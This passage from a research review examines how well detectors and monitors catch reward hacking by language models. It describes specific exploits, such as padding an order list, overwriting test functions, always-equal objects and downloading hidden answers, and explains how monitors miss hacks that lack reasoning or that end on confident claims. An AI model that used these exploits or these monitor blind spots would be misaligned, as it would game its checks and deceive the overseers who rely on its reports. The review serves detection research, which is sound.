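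*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. It trains a model to adopt an alternate personality that reports honestly on what the model has done. Although the training included no examples of reward hacking, the method classified reward hacking with 96.0% accuracy on a model that Anthropic had built for research on misbehavior. The paper takes this as evidence of a general capacity for honest self-reporting that carries over to new failures.

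The lack of training examples rules out memorized hacks, but not cues that reward hacking shares with the failures in the training data. A result on one purpose-built model also may not hold for hacks that arise elsewhere. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-14B, linear probes were 81.0% accurate on topics held out of training, against 90.6% for the alternate personality. The comparison held out topics, not exploit types, but it suggests that a linear probe can miss information the model can report.

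Researchers might also be able to build a detector from the parts of the definition of reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* uses separate probes for whether a model judges a solution to be correct, whether it expects the solution to earn the reward, and whether it reasons about an exploit. A solution that the model expects to pass but judges to be wrong would be suspicious whatever the exploit. The paper does not try to classify responses, so this idea still needs to be tested. Such a detector would also have to avoid flagging honest attempts that the model judges to be imperfect.

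### New models with familiar exploits

Some studies report success on "unseen" cases that involve no new exploit type. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each model had a control adapter trained on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter trained on School of Reward Hacks.

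They recorded the activations for every token in the last four layers. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They compressed these features and trained a logistic classifier to tell which adapter had produced them. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over all tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

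The test used adapters trained on mixtures that contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacks. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the responses and compared the monitor's flags with those labels using F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

The mixtures are new to the monitor, but the hacks in them all come from School of Reward Hacks, as in training. The classifier can also rely on the adapter's identity, because in training every token from the hack adapter is labeled as hacking, even in an honest sentence. The monitor's average score rises with the share of hacks in the mixture, but the score of a detector that responded to traces of the fine-tuning would rise too.

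The F1 scores could be better evidence, because all the responses in one test come from the same adapter. A monitor that recognized only the adapter would give them all much the same score. But if it flagged everything, its F1 could still be high. If hacks are the positive class and make up a share p of the responses, flagging every response gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If 82% of responses are hacks, a detector that flags every response gets an F1 of 0.90. An F1 of 0.90 therefore means little unless we know how common the hacks are. An AUROC for hacks against honest responses from the same adapter would not have this problem. To also test a new exploit type, the researchers could remove one type from the hack adapter's training data and add it to a mixture.

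### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIFT, a method that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how the model's weights would need to change to make a given response more likely. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient for a small set of weights and compresses it into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It then sorts the vectors into two clusters, and a language model reads 16 typical responses from each to identify which cluster contains the hacks.

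The tests include exploits that are hard to see in the text. In the math and coding tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that the model could use while writing plausible reasoning. The researchers swapped in a wrong hint to test whether a correct response depended on the original, and counted the response as a hack if it did. In a set of logic puzzles, the model could guess among the multiple-choice answers. GRIFT scored an F1 of about 0.8 on the coding tasks, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.1. Hacks and honest responses had similar lengths in the math tasks and the puzzles, so length is unlikely to explain the results there.

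However, GRIFT was not tested on loopholes excluded from fitting. It forms new clusters from the responses in each setting and at each stage of training. This might make it useful against new exploits, because a person would only have to inspect 32 responses to label the clusters. But the hacks have to be common enough to form a cluster, and the person has to recognize them. In the math tasks, F1 fell from 0.77 early in training to 0.16 by the time 92% of responses were hacks, because the method tends to split the data into more even groups. Very rare hacks could cause the same problem.

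The paper also concludes that linear classifiers cannot detect these hacks from activations, because one that it trained had an F1 of only about 0.49. Its own results contradict this. Sorting the same activations into two clusters gave an F1 of 0.65, and assigning a vector h to the nearer of two cluster centers, a and b, is a linear rule:

|h − b|² − |h − a|² = 2h · (a − b) + constant

A linear classifier can therefore reach 0.65, and training must have failed to find it. A low score for one probe doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

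Wang and colleagues could test GRIFT on new exploit types by using the cluster centers from the math tasks to score coding responses from the same model. If the centers still separated hacks from honest work, the gradients of math hacks and coding hacks would have something in common.

| Study | What the detector was built from | What it was tested on | New exploit type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 32 of 33 exploit types | The remaining type, from the same dataset | Yes |
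| Beigi and colleagues | One of three exploit types | The other two | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues | Deception, sycophancy or hallucination | Hacks in three training environments | Yes for test overwriting; the others resemble the training data |
| *Split Personality Training* | Data without reward hacking | Hacking by one purpose-built model | Yes |
| Meek and colleagues | Coding hacks | Language tasks | Yes, but for steering |
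| *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | A control adapter and a hack adapter | Adapters trained on mixtures of the same data | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Responses from each setting | The same setting | No |

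## Do text monitors recognize exploits that nobody described to them?

Text monitors recognize some undescribed exploits, but a capable monitor can also describe a new exploit accurately and still not flag it. Developers usually don't train text monitors on labeled hacks, so researchers hold out an exploit type by leaving it out of the monitor's instructions. This is weaker than holding out a type from a probe's training data, because the text monitor's underlying model was probably trained on text about common exploits, such as hard-coding test answers. A good test needs an exploit that few people have written about.

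### Padding the order list

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) builds such a test around a clerical task. An agent must check four orders against their delivery records. For each order, it must record the outcome and the quantity delivered, cite the evidence, and mark the order complete. The system also contains two orders that aren't part of the task. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete.

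An agent can game this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without valid evidence. It can also add orders from outside the task and complete those, which Kezendirane calls scope padding. If the agent has finished two of the four required orders, its score is 2/4, or 0.50. If it then adds and completes two outside orders, the score rises to (2 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.67, although two required orders are still unfinished.

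A program labeled the runs. It replayed each one in a fresh copy of the environment and checked whether the agent had used a known exploit. It then reversed the exploit in the final state, for example by restoring the removed orders, and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the exploit had inflated it.

This procedure separates hacks from honest failures with the same score. In one illustration with six orders, three agents each score 1.0 but have only three correct orders. The first removes the unfinished orders, the second marks them complete without doing them, and the third makes honest mistakes in its entries. Reversing the exploits lowers the first two scores to 0.5. The third agent's score stays at 1.0 because it used no exploit.

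Kezendirane compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google. When they did the task themselves, Llama succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Gemini in 9 of 10. As monitors, they received the task, the agent's final report and, in most tests, the full action log. Some tests added a computed list of changes, including facts such as whether a removed order belonged to the task.

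Neither prompt mentioned padding. One defined manipulation as only the two known exploits. The other defined it by its effect, as an action that "raises the visible score without corresponding real progress", and gave the known exploits as examples. It also stated that failing the task is not manipulation in itself.

Gemini caught all 10 scripted examples of the known exploits and flagged none of 10 honest runs. It flagged none of 5 padding runs under either prompt. Kezendirane then repeated the test with 25 new padding runs and 25 honest runs in which the agent had also left two required orders unfinished:

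| Detector | Padding runs flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, effect-based prompt, action log | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Llama 8B, action log | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 8B, action log and list of changes | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Two fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

### A correct description and a wrong verdict

Gemini's explanations usually described the padding but did not connect it to the score. In the first test, Gemini accurately described the agent's work on orders outside the task in 16 of 20 judgments, then classified the run as an incomplete task. In the second test, which used the effect-based prompt and the action log, all 25 explanations mentioned the extra work.

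Gemini's verdict is somewhat defensible under the effect-based prompt, because the agent completed the extra orders correctly and a reader might count that as "real progress". But a monitor that calculated the score with and without the extra orders would find that they raised it from 0.50 to 0.67 while the required work stayed the same. Kezendirane suggests asking monitors to do this calculation, though nobody has tested the idea.

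Another useful control would be to name padding in Gemini's prompt. The resulting change in Gemini's verdicts would be the text monitor's version of the generalization gap. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the exploit being new.

Llama, by contrast, separated padding from honest work perfectly when given the action log, so it would have had a perfect score on a leave-one-type-out test. But it gave the same wrong reason in all 25 explanations, that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had in fact added other ones. Llama seems to have reacted to a change in the order list but mistaken additions for removals.

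This isn't certain, because a model's explanation may not reveal what determined its score. One way to check is to change the task so that the user asks the agent to include the two extra orders. A monitor that reacts to any change in the list would still flag the work, even though it is now honest.

Other results suggest that Llama's perfect separation was fragile. It flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs when given the list of changes, which should have made the task easier. With only the action log, the monitor still flagged 46% of honest failures and 34% of honest successes in a separate set of runs by a small Llama agent. Most of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the false alarms.

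The two fixed rules check whether the agent removed an unfinished required order or marked something complete without valid evidence. In 60 runs by a Llama agent that nobody had asked to cheat, they caught all 14 attempts at the known exploits and raised one false alarm on 35 honest failures, as expected, because they use the same conditions as the labels. With the effect-based prompt and the list of changes, Gemini caught 9 of the 14, also with one false alarm. As a monitor, Llama caught 4 with no false alarms under that prompt, and 13 with 20 false alarms under the other prompt. Rules are the better choice for these known exploits, but combining them with Gemini would still miss the padding.

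All the padding runs in these tests came from one script, so the 95% interval for Gemini's recall, 0% to 13%, covers only further runs of that script. Gemini was also the only capable monitor, and it ran with minimal thinking. A stronger model, or the same model with more time to reason, might have recognized padding as an exploit. A small agent attempted padding without any prompting in 9 of 300 runs and raised its score once, so the exploit isn't purely artificial.

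### Hacks that depend on context

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found similar mistakes in a larger benchmark with many more exploits. The benchmark has 517 coding transcripts, 268 of them with hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks cover 54 types, but the monitors did not receive the list.

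GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared ten. The scores are F1 averaged over the hacked and honest classes, not the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly balanced. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but caught very few hacks.

Comparison may help because the other transcripts show the monitor what ordinary work looks like. All the models were better at identifying the type of hack when more of the transcripts in a group were honest. But comparison could also make it easier to notice surface differences between the hacks and the honest transcripts that Claude wrote.

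Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether monitors could identify the type of hack they had found. Scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.95 for hacks visible in the form of the code, such as edited tests, and between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They conclude that contextual hacks are harder for models to detect. However, the score counts only hacks that the monitor had already flagged, so it doesn't measure detection. A monitor with a low score may be flagging the right transcripts for the wrong reasons, as Llama appears to have done with padding.

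The hacks that monitors missed are more informative about recognition. The researchers read 34 transcripts per model and found that monitors often accepted a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it or because the agent had disclosed the flaw in its work. Monitors also classified degenerate solutions as merely poor engineering, even after the researchers made the prompt more explicit. As with Gemini's failure on padding, the monitor identifies the work as deficient but does not recognize that the deficiency serves to raise the score.

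If a user approves work without noticing the hack in it, the hack is still dishonest. A monitor therefore has to work out what the user knew and wanted, and can't rely on the user saying "looks good."

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that counts as a hack almost entirely because of its context. An agent had to group related telecom records. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, and converted them to the required format. The result was correct and passed all ten tests. Searching for, downloading and converting files are ordinary steps that might have been legitimate research in another task. Here they were a hack because the files contained the answers the agent was supposed to work out.

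Transcripts can also lack the evidence that a monitor needs. Zheng and colleagues tested whether monitors could distinguish runs that exploited a weakness from runs that were only exposed to one. A monitor that read only transcripts was 36% accurate, while a system that also recorded events in the testing infrastructure, such as which files reached the grader, was 96% accurate. The difference reflects both missing evidence and poor judgment, so it does not show how well the transcript monitor would have done with the same evidence.

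### Hacks without the agent's reasoning

A monitor may catch an unfamiliar exploit because the agent explains what it is doing. *Terminal Wrench* tested how much this helps by removing the explanation. GPT-5.4 read the hacks in their original form, in a version with explicit mentions of hacking rewritten, and in a version with only the agent's actions and their results. The study compared its scores with those for 2,352 honest runs:

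| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Mean suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

The AUROC falls by only 0.05 without the agent's reasoning, so the monitor doesn't depend entirely on the agent's words. However, recall falls by almost half.

The effect of rewriting also depends on the exploit. Rewriting lowers AUROC most, by 0.04, for hacks that use a trivially simple method that happens to pass, and by 0.03 for hacks that satisfy the wording of the requirements but violate their intent. Both kinds can look like honest work. A simple algorithm might be an elegant solution or a way to avoid solving the problem, and the agent's reasoning may be the clearest evidence of which it is.

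The size of these losses is uncertain because the study seems to have altered only the hacks. The honest runs have the same mean score, 0.178, in all three comparisons, so they apparently kept their commentary. The test would make detection look easier than it is if innocent explanations lowered the honest runs' scores, or if missing commentary raised the hacks' scores.

The original AUROC of 0.97 may also be partly due to agents mentioning their instructions to look for exploits, since in that comparison only the agents that produced the hacks had received them. Comparing the hacks with the dataset's 1,216 honest solutions by agents given the same instructions would help rule this out.

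Detection also varied with the model that wrote the hack. Monitoring only actions and results gave an AUROC of 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A monitor that detects one model's exploits well may do worse on another's, even in the same environments.

### When the agent sounds successful

An agent's confident language can also make a bad run look good. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's records contradict it. For example, a customer-service agent tells a passenger that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. These agents failed the benchmark's check, so their false claims are not reward hacking. But a reward hacking monitor also has to work out what an agent's actions achieved instead of relying on the agent's claims.

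Five language-model judges had to tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Across five prompts, the highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with admissions of failure.

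Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. This is probably part of the explanation, but Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message. If confident endings were the main problem, the improvement should have been larger. When Advani removed everything the agent wrote, leaving only the user's requests and the tool outputs, the AUROC was 0.61. The judge apparently also had trouble working out from the actions whether the agent had done the right thing.

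Advani reports an even lower AUROC, at most 0.54, on AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents use simulated apps. This result is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. The test asked them whether each task was complete, and compared false successes with failures that the agents had reported honestly. The tasks in both groups were incomplete, so a perfect judge of completion would rate them all as failures and have an AUROC of about 0.5.

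Classifiers based on word counts did better than the judges on tau2-bench, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks. But when Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. That isn't far above Sonnet's 0.64, although the test sets differ. Much of the classifiers' advantage therefore came from domain-specific vocabulary, and a developer would need new labeled examples for each new domain.

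### Why some judges look almost perfect

The judges in *EvilGenie* did far better. The study tested them on 308 solutions to programming-contest problems, 12 of which human reviewers had confirmed as reward hacks. GPT-5 caught 10 of the 12 and raised three false alarms. On problems with correct and unambiguous tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. Both of the hacks GPT-5 missed involved a problem with an incorrect test, and the judge did not receive the tests.

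These judges had an easier job. Their prompt listed the main exploits, including hard-coding outputs, reading the test files and modifying the tests, so they were mostly looking for things already described to them. Each judge also read only a problem statement and a single solution file, rather than a long transcript with a confident closing message that could mislead it. The result is consistent with Gemini's perfect score on the scripted exploits that Kezendirane's prompts described, but it provides little evidence about exploits like padding.

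Twelve hacks are also too few for a precise estimate. People reviewed every solution that at least one detection method flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that all the methods missed would probably count as honest work. This makes the judges look slightly better than they are.

A monitor can score well on a broad collection of hacks and still miss a new one. Quan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that missed every padding run, on six public datasets without additional training. Its pooled AUROC was 0.960, and it flagged only 2.2% of honest responses. It was 99.7% accurate on reward tampering, in which an agent might replace a checking function with one that always passes. Such exploits are often blatant, and researchers have described them many times. Padding, by contrast, involves real, correctly done work, and its effect is clear only from how the score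 is calculated.

### Current monitors on long transcripts

Gabor and colleagues expected hacks to be harder to detect in larger codebases with more complex goals, and later results support this. Quan and colleagues compared models on six datasets. Two of these contain long tool-use transcripts, including Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on those two datasets than on the other four, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Length may not be the only reason, because the types of exploit and the ways of collecting them also differed.

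*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested newer models on much longer transcripts. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 runs in which agents did machine-learning research. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. Some hacks are general, such as writing a fake results file. Others are specific to the task, such as returning meaningless tokens during a test of how fast a language model generates text.

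The monitor has to identify the exact commands that make up the hack. Precision is the share of the commands it names that really belong to the hack, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that it finds. All figures are averages over transcripts:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
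| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 58% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the detection results above, because a monitor could correctly flag a run but name the wrong command. Every transcript contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would flag a run that contains no hack.

Much of the difficulty may lie in finding the hack rather than recognizing it. In 128 of the transcripts, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.2 insert the hack into an honest run. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the inserted commands were reward hacking, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. As monitors, the same two models found only a little over half of the hacking commands. They could apparently recognize many of these hacks when the commands were pointed out to them, but missed them among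 hundreds of other commands.

The remaining 41 transcripts contain hacks that agents produced on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the runs for candidates before people reviewed them, so hacks that it could not recognize are probably missing from the benchmark. This makes HackBench a weak test of truly unfamiliar exploits, and monitors could do worse on those than the table suggests.

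## Do detectors built from staged hacks catch hacks that arise in training?

Many of the hacks discussed so far were staged. GPT-4o wrote those in School of Reward Hacks on request, GLM-5.2 inserted most of those in HackBench, and Deshpande and colleagues present their benchmark partly as a way to produce synthetic hacks at scale. Developers worry more about hacks that a model finds during reinforcement learning and repeats because they earn reward. Even when the exploit is the same, a detector that relies on something only the staging adds can catch the staged hack and miss the learned one.

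### What staging adds and leaves out

The most obvious addition is the instruction to cheat. Suppose hacking shifts a response's activations by a vector c, and an instruction to hack shifts them by a vector e. If the honest examples come from ordinary prompts, the difference-in-means direction is

d = c + e

A hack that the model finds under reward comes without the instruction, so it shifts the activations only by c. To see how much this matters, let c and e be at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3, and let activations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. These invented numbers give the following AUROCs:

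| Detector built from | Tested on elicited hacks | Tested on hacks found under reward |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited hacks (d = c + e) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Hacks found under reward (d = c) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A developer who had only elicited hacks to test on would choose the first detector, which performs close to chance on hacks that arise in training. The effect of the instruction cancels if the honest examples also come from agents that were told to hack, because then d = (c + e) − e = c.

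This repair assumes that c is the same for both kinds of hack, which may be wrong. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a coding model that learned to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every check against an expected answer succeeds. At step 40 of training, the model described this in its reasoning as a legitimate way to match the target. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem, and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." In its reasoning about a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share it described as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it described as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

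A model told to cheat is probably closer to the later stage from the start. A detector built from that model's hacks could learn to recognize cheating that the model acknowledges and miss the early hacks, where the reasoning gives no hint that anything is wrong.

Elicited hacks may also lack some of the activations that accompany learned hacks. Models often turn to hacking when honest work earns little reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. Both ended up hacking on medium and hard problems. On easier ones, Llama still turned to hacking, but Phi kept solving the problems honestly. *Breaking Bad* (2026) argues that activations associated with a task going badly drive reward hacking. A model that cheats on an easy problem because a prompt told it to may not have those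 activations.

The reasoning in staged hacks can also differ from the reasoning in hacks that arise in training. In work on early signs of hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning that leads to an exploit. The original model assigned this reasoning a higher probability than it assigned to reasoning from prompted or unrelated models. Prompted reasoning therefore seems to be less like what the model would produce by itself.

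Asking a model for hacks also changes how often it hacks. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Most hacks collected by prompting Qwen would therefore be ones it rarely produces unprompted.

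### How much detection suffers

The medical chat result from Wong and colleagues comes fairly close to a direct comparison of staged and learned hacks. On sycophancy that a model had learned under reward, their probe built from elicited sycophancy did much worse than the one built from learned hacks. Elicitation may explain part of the difference, but the subject and prompts also changed. To isolate the effect of elicitation, researchers could ask a model to agree with the wrong diagnoses in the same patient questions, build one probe from those responses and another from an equal number of learned hacks, and test both on new learned hacks.

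*hacktrace* reports a more encouraging result. Detectors built from runs where the model had permission to cheat still caught most of the shortcuts it took without permission. This fits the algebra above, because the hacked and honest runs had the same permission, so its effect canceled out. Permission also encourages cheating less strongly than an instruction does, so a model that cheats when permitted may be more like one that hacks unasked.

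Detection can depend on what a model learned earlier, even among hacks learned under reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained these models and the original in coding environments that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack, but monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks. Those models hacked on some tasks where hacks are harder to catch, so the way they wrote their hacks may not explain the whole difference. A recall figure from one model's training run may therefore not hold for another model in the same environments.

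Khursheed and colleagues also found that a model can learn to hack in training without hacking much more on a staged test. Training in the coding environments raised the original model's hack rate from 3% to 38% on programming problems whose tests contradict the task, but only slightly on School of Reward Hacks. Training on the constitution lowered hacking on School of Reward Hacks, and models trained this way still hacked less there after the coding runs, but they still learned to hack in code. Testing only on School of Reward Hacks would therefore have underestimated how much hacking the coding runs taught. The two tests also differ in subject and format, so the gap is not purely an effect of staging.

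In some experiments, hacks arise in training but are also partly staged. Jose and Stastny's model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, but its system prompt hinted at the available hacks. A detector built from these runs could still respond to the hints. Wong and colleagues warn that priming a model to hack may change how results carry over to new environments, and they designed their own environments so that hacking appears without prompting or fine-tuning.

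### A direction built from sentences about shortcuts

Wu and Tang report the most striking transfer from staged text to hacks that arise in training. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, the first sentence describes a plan to raise a ticket-closure metric by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. They ran 60 of the pairs through a model, took the activations at each sentence's last token, and computed the difference-in-means direction between the two kinds of sentence. This direction ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

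They then used this "shortcut" direction to score programming solutions that the models wrote during reinforcement learning. The models had not been asked to hack, but they could overwrite the function that ran the tests. For about the first ten steps, the models often replaced this function with new tests that their own solutions failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with print statements that check nothing. The average shortcut score rose along with the hack rate, and the score separated hacked responses from the others with an AUROC of 0.97.

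The direction cannot depend on memorized code, because the sentences used to build it contain none. It also came from the models before this training, so it did not depend on hacks that the training produced. Rebuilding it from the trained models gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But both versions used the same sentences, and rewording them might change the direction much more, as Noël found for evaluation awareness.

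The only exploit tested was overwriting the test function, so every hack contains a rewritten test function, and searching for one would probably separate hacks from honest solutions almost perfectly. Wu and Tang compared the shortcut direction with directions for verbosity, formality and code style, which had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. A general difference in style is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the shortcut direction could be responding to either cheating or the presence of test code.

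The models' early attempts could help answer this. A response that replaces the tests with real assertions and one that replaces them with print statements both rewrite the function, but only the second removes the check. If the shortcut score is much higher for the second, the score must depend on more than the rewriting. Honest solutions in which a user had asked the model to write the tests would also be a useful comparison.

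Wu and Tang tried to match the sentences in each pair in length, structure and phrasing, but they controlled the wording only partly. In the three shortcut pairs the paper prints, every shortcut sentence contains "so I can" and mentions a score, while every honest sentence contains "so I should". A word counter could separate those pairs by "can" and "should" alone, so the perfect result on held-out pairs is weak evidence that the direction captures the concept. These phrases are probably rare in programming solutions, so they don't easily explain the 0.97, but they may have added irrelevant features to the direction, which could cause false alarms in ordinary prose.

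Wu and Tang used the same procedure to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. These also ranked their own held-out sentences perfectly, but they tracked hacking much less closely. The deception scores of hacked and honest responses overlapped considerably, and the evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini but stayed mostly flat in Llama. All three concepts seem relevant to reward hacking, and a developer without learned hacks to test on could not have told from the sentence data which direction would work.

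The researchers then used the shortcut score as a penalty during training. Wong and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy measured before training poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

### A monitor prepared before the hacking began

Another approach is to learn how a model's activations normally change as it works, then use that description to watch for hacking. *Towards Effective Theory of LLMs* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) proposed a framework for this called Representational Effective Theory. As a language model writes, its activations form a path with one point per token. The framework compresses this path into a much simpler sequence of "macrostates", somewhat as temperature and pressure summarize the motion of a gas. It learns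 them with a self-supervised method, in which a network predicts its own representations without human labels.

Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared such a monitor on an early checkpoint (saved version) of a coding model, without using any model-generated hacks. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it in a later checkpoint and located it within the responses. The macrostates moved from problem solving to reasoning about an exploit, and then to carrying it out.

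This test is closer to a developer's real situation than most, because the monitor existed before the hacking became common. The monitor also can't have learned to detect an instruction to cheat, as it might have from model-written hacks, though its hand-written examples could introduce other cues. But reinforcement learning can concentrate on a single successful exploit, as it did in Wu and Tang's experiment, and catching one exploit is little evidence that the monitor would catch another.

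A macrostate for reasoning about an exploit could reflect a plan to raise the score, or only talk of tests and loopholes. Comparing the monitor with a word counter and testing it on honest responses that discuss exploits could help tell these apart. Qu also used the macrostates to steer the model, which reduced hacking and preserved correct, honest answers. This suggests the macrostates are connected to hacking, but it doesn't show which features the monitor uses to detect it.

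### Forecasting hacks from the model's own assessments

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME) describes a measure meant to warn of hacking before it becomes common. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a flawed set of tests that allowed three types of exploit. A solution could return an object that equals any value it is compared with, exit before the tests finish, or use `conftest.py`, a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically. The researchers checked which solutions worked by using a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

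At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the same hacked solutions and asked three questions about each: whether it solves the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what mechanism would explain any difference. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three grades were at least 4. The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and the model's own hack rate reached a sustained 25% around step 164. The 40-step lead depends on both thresholds, although the paper reports that the score also crossed before the hack rate did when its threshold was set near 0.35.

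Both numbers rise during training, so a lead alone could be a coincidence. The researchers therefore grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by their current hack rate and PRIME score, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Hack rate now | Later rate, low PRIME score | Later rate, medium PRIME score | Later rate, high PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
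| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that barely hacked but had a high PRIME score went on to hack more than one that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. This is useful evidence, but the comparison does not hold the training step constant. The hack rate stays low for a long time before it rises, and among checkpoints with a low rate, those with high PRIME scores are probably later ones, which are closer to the rise anyway. Comparing different runs at the same step would be a stricter test.

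The timing may also differ under other training recipes. *SimHack* (2026), which analyzes 325 reinforcement learning runs with 33 recipes, concludes that when hacking starts depends on the recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Its simulator accounts for the recipe and predicts the starting point with a median error of 11.3%. A PRIME score of 0.35 might therefore mean 40 steps of warning in one setup and many more or fewer in another.

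The solutions and questions stay the same, so changes in their wording can't explain a rise in the PRIME score. But the questions raise the possibility of an exploit, and the score covers only hacked solutions, so a model that had come to describe exploits in every solution could also score high. It would help to report how often the model describes an exploit in honest solutions.

A high PRIME score can be a warning that a model could quickly return to hacking, but it does not mean that the model is currently hacking. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests at about step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and hacking took only 22 steps to reach 25% again, compared with 164 the first time.

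The researchers also tested whether the measure was tied to particular exploits. In separate runs from the same checkpoint, they blocked two of the three exploit types and continued training. Each time, the model switched to the remaining exploit, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit when asked rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. Because the model had already encountered all three exploits, this shows that PRIME can track a switch between known exploits, but not that it would anticipate a new one.

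The activation version comes closer to a leave-one-type-out test. The researchers built a difference-in-means direction for each of the three questions from examples where the model's answer received a high or low grade. The AUROCs on held-out examples were 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for predicting the flawed tests and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. They fell to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81 when the test examples came from a held-out exploit type.

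A loss of about 0.04 is small, but these numbers measure how well the directions predict the grade that the model's answer will get, not how well they detect hacks. Three types is also a very small sample. The directions showed the earliest signs of change, but the researchers built them from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer would therefore need an earlier run in which hacking had already become common, or would have to rely on the questions alone.

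### Detectors that need no staged hacks

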